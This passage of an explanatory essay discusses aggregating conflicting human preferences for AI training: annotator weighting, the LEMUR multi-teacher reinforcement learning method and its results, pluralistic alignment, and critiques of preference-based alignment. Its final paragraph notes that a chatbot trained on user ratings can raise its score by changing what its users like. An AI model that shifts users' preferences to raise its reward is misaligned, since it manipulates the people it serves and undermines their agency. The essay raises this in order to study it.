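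Giving some people priority can be justified when the question is what counts as harmful. If most annotators don't notice a form of discrimination, training on the majority view will teach the model to ignore it. Choosing annotators from the people most affected can be fairer and may also give more accurate answers, because those people tend to know more about the harm. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) studies this choice when the budget allows only a limited number of comparisons. It proves that suitable weights on different groups can meet any feasible set of minimum requirements for them. But if the welfare function stresses the worst-off strongly enough, the weights stop mattering and the best allocation raises the lowest group as far as possible.

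### LEMUR keeps each teacher separate

A third alternative is to keep people's judgements apart and postpone the compromise. This is the design of LEMUR, the method by Adikari and colleagues. Each person who gives comparisons, called a teacher, has a separate reward model that trains only on that teacher's answers. Training has three stages:

1. The agent explores without a reward from the environment, seeking states unlike those it has visited before. This supplies varied behaviour for the teachers to compare.
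2. Each teacher compares pairs of short segments, and the matching reward model learns from the answers.
3. Six policies train on the learned rewards. Each has its own weight vector over the teachers, and all six share a memory of past transitions.

The second and third stages repeat, and the algorithm recalculates the stored rewards whenever the reward models change. The weights in the third stage determine how much each teacher counts. LEMUR spreads these weights across the possible trade-offs and adjusts them during training.

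Adikari and colleagues tested LEMUR on four simulated tasks, mainly with two scripted teachers who weighted the underlying objectives differently. On a hopping robot, LEMUR's hypervolume was 62% larger than that of the preference-based method by Mu and colleagues, which treats all answers as coming from one teacher. On the other three tasks, the two methods were within a standard deviation of each other. LEMUR also performed well when the teachers disagreed more strongly. On a running robot, one teacher gave speed a weight of 0.9 and the other 0.1, and both still received more than 90% of the return they got from agents trained on the true rewards.

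That last figure scores each teacher on whichever policy served them best, and the best policy may have differed between the two teachers. This is fair if each customer has their own robot, but too generous if they share one. The Gini score of a single run is a better test for a shared robot, and it was 4,886 for LEMUR and 3,313 for the method by Mu and colleagues. The researchers still used the true rewards to find the best run, while real teachers would have to find it by watching.

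The experiments give weaker support to the claim that combining conflicting rewards harms performance. One baseline pooled all the answers into one reward model, and another averaged the teachers' separate rewards. Both learned little. But on the running robot, averaging the two teachers' weights gives speed and energy a weight of 0.5 each, and a single agent should be able to learn to maximise an ordinary reward like that. In another test, all six LEMUR policies maximised the same Gini score and did about as well as six policies with different weights. The baselines may have failed because each trained a single policy, without five others to share experience with. Removing the shared memory from LEMUR hurt performance more than removing any other part tested.

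In the small trial, the researchers were the teachers. They answered the questions over eight sessions, and the agent trained between sessions. Adikari and colleagues report that LEMUR learned a gait that balanced the teachers' wishes for speed and calm movement. They judged this by watching the robot move and give no score. They also didn't ask outsiders to choose among the policies. Each teacher gave 200 answers, far fewer than the 3,900 that scripted teachers normally gave on this task, though in simulation 260 were enough for adequate policies.

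### Who may choose from the front?

Adikari and colleagues say that LEMUR is meant to find the trade-offs, and that deciding which is fair is a separate task. Research on pluralistic alignment, which aims to build AI systems that can serve people with conflicting values, also separates these two tasks.

Vamplew and colleagues argue that multi-objective reinforcement learning suits this aim. They take three goals from earlier work on pluralistic alignment: a system should handle several values, let people adjust the balance between them, and take account of a diverse group. Training on a vector reward for many weightings already covers the values and the balance between them. For a group, they propose two levels of scoring. Each person i has a utility function uᵢ that turns a policy's return vector V(π) into one number, and a welfare function then combines these numbers. With the generalised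 Gini function, this gives

welfare of π = g₁ × (lowest uᵢ(V(π))) + g₂ × (second lowest) + …

where g₁ is the largest weight and each later one is smaller.

Vamplew and colleagues argue that this can serve everyone only if the objectives include everything that anyone affected considers relevant and the choice of policy reflects all of their interests. The delivery robot doesn't meet the first condition because it has no objective for noise. Meeting that condition could require many objectives, but most existing algorithms are efficient only with a few. One well-known theory of basic human values lists ten, and treating each person as an objective could require far more. In 2024 Vamplew and colleagues knew of no agent that combined all three goals.

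The second condition is harder, because knowing the Pareto front doesn't settle who may choose from it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) lists ways to decide, including equal weights, weights by population, consensus, a random draw, user choice and public deliberation, and points out that each reflects a different moral priority. Safety limits raise the same issue, since someone has to decide which options to remove, and removing them may silence some groups more than others. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) presents weight-conditioned policies as one tool for pluralistic alignment, but describes a framework that assesses the legitimacy of the values separately from how they are measured and combined.

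Vamplew and colleagues concede much of this. They expect that a utility function fixed in advance will represent average preferences and neglect minority views, and they note that consulting people or holding a vote is slow and has the known flaws of voting systems. Customers could still vote for the fast, noisy policy A while the residents who hear it have no vote.

This objection limits what the technical work can achieve, but the front is still useful to whoever decides. A pooled reward gives them one compromise without showing the alternatives, whereas a front lets them see what they would give up with each option. If they also have a set of policies, they can change their minds without retraining the agent. Leaving the choice to the user is easiest to defend when the consequences fall on the user, as with the length of a summary, and much harder when they fall on others, as with a robot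 that drives past other people's homes.

### When people choose against their own interests

All these methods aim to satisfy people's stated choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that this is a mistake for a general assistant that helps someone over a long period. Preferences change as people learn, reflect or adapt to what is available. They also depend on the question asked. Most users might say they would enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories, yet many of them might oppose it after considering how it affects writers.

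Other researchers have made related objections. *Positive Alignment* (2026) gives the example of users who prefer flattery to truth, or a quick answer to real understanding. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) observes that training on human feedback treats a deep moral commitment the same as a passing taste. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) goes further and rejects aggregated preferences as a target, arguing that even coherent and widely accepted preferences can ruin a society.

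A partial answer is to aim for informed preferences, meaning what people would want if they knew more or had thought longer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that this helps when someone is mistaken. It doesn't help when a person's values really change, because neither the old values nor the new ones need be better informed. They propose that an assistant should instead follow standards for its role, which the people concerned would negotiate. On this view, a good assistant respects its user's values, doesn't manipulate them, and doesn't pretend to know the best option when the choice is truly hard.

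The best reply is that people must still make choices under these standards. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) points out that the norms of a role can conflict as preferences do, and a good assistant may have to choose between honesty and kindness with no rule for weighing them. Someone must also write the standards, and a designer who overrules users for their own good may be wrong about what is good for them. Cameron Pattison of Vanderbilt University defends preference-based alignment because it has no fixed principles and keeps updating, which lets people correct visible harms without first agreeing on an ideal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves keep a role for preferences, as evidence of what people value and as something an assistant must learn in order to help.

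If preferences are evidence, a system should let people revise them. A weight-conditioned policy does this well, since a user can enter new weights at any time. But the new weights don't show whether the user changed their mind after reflection or because the system influenced them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form some of their preferences while using a system, so their satisfaction doesn't prove that the system respected their agency.

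The risk that an agent will influence its user's preferences depends partly on the training method. When an algorithm draws the preference weights at random before each episode, the agent can't raise its score by influencing them, but a chatbot that trains on its own users' ratings can raise its score by changing what those users like.
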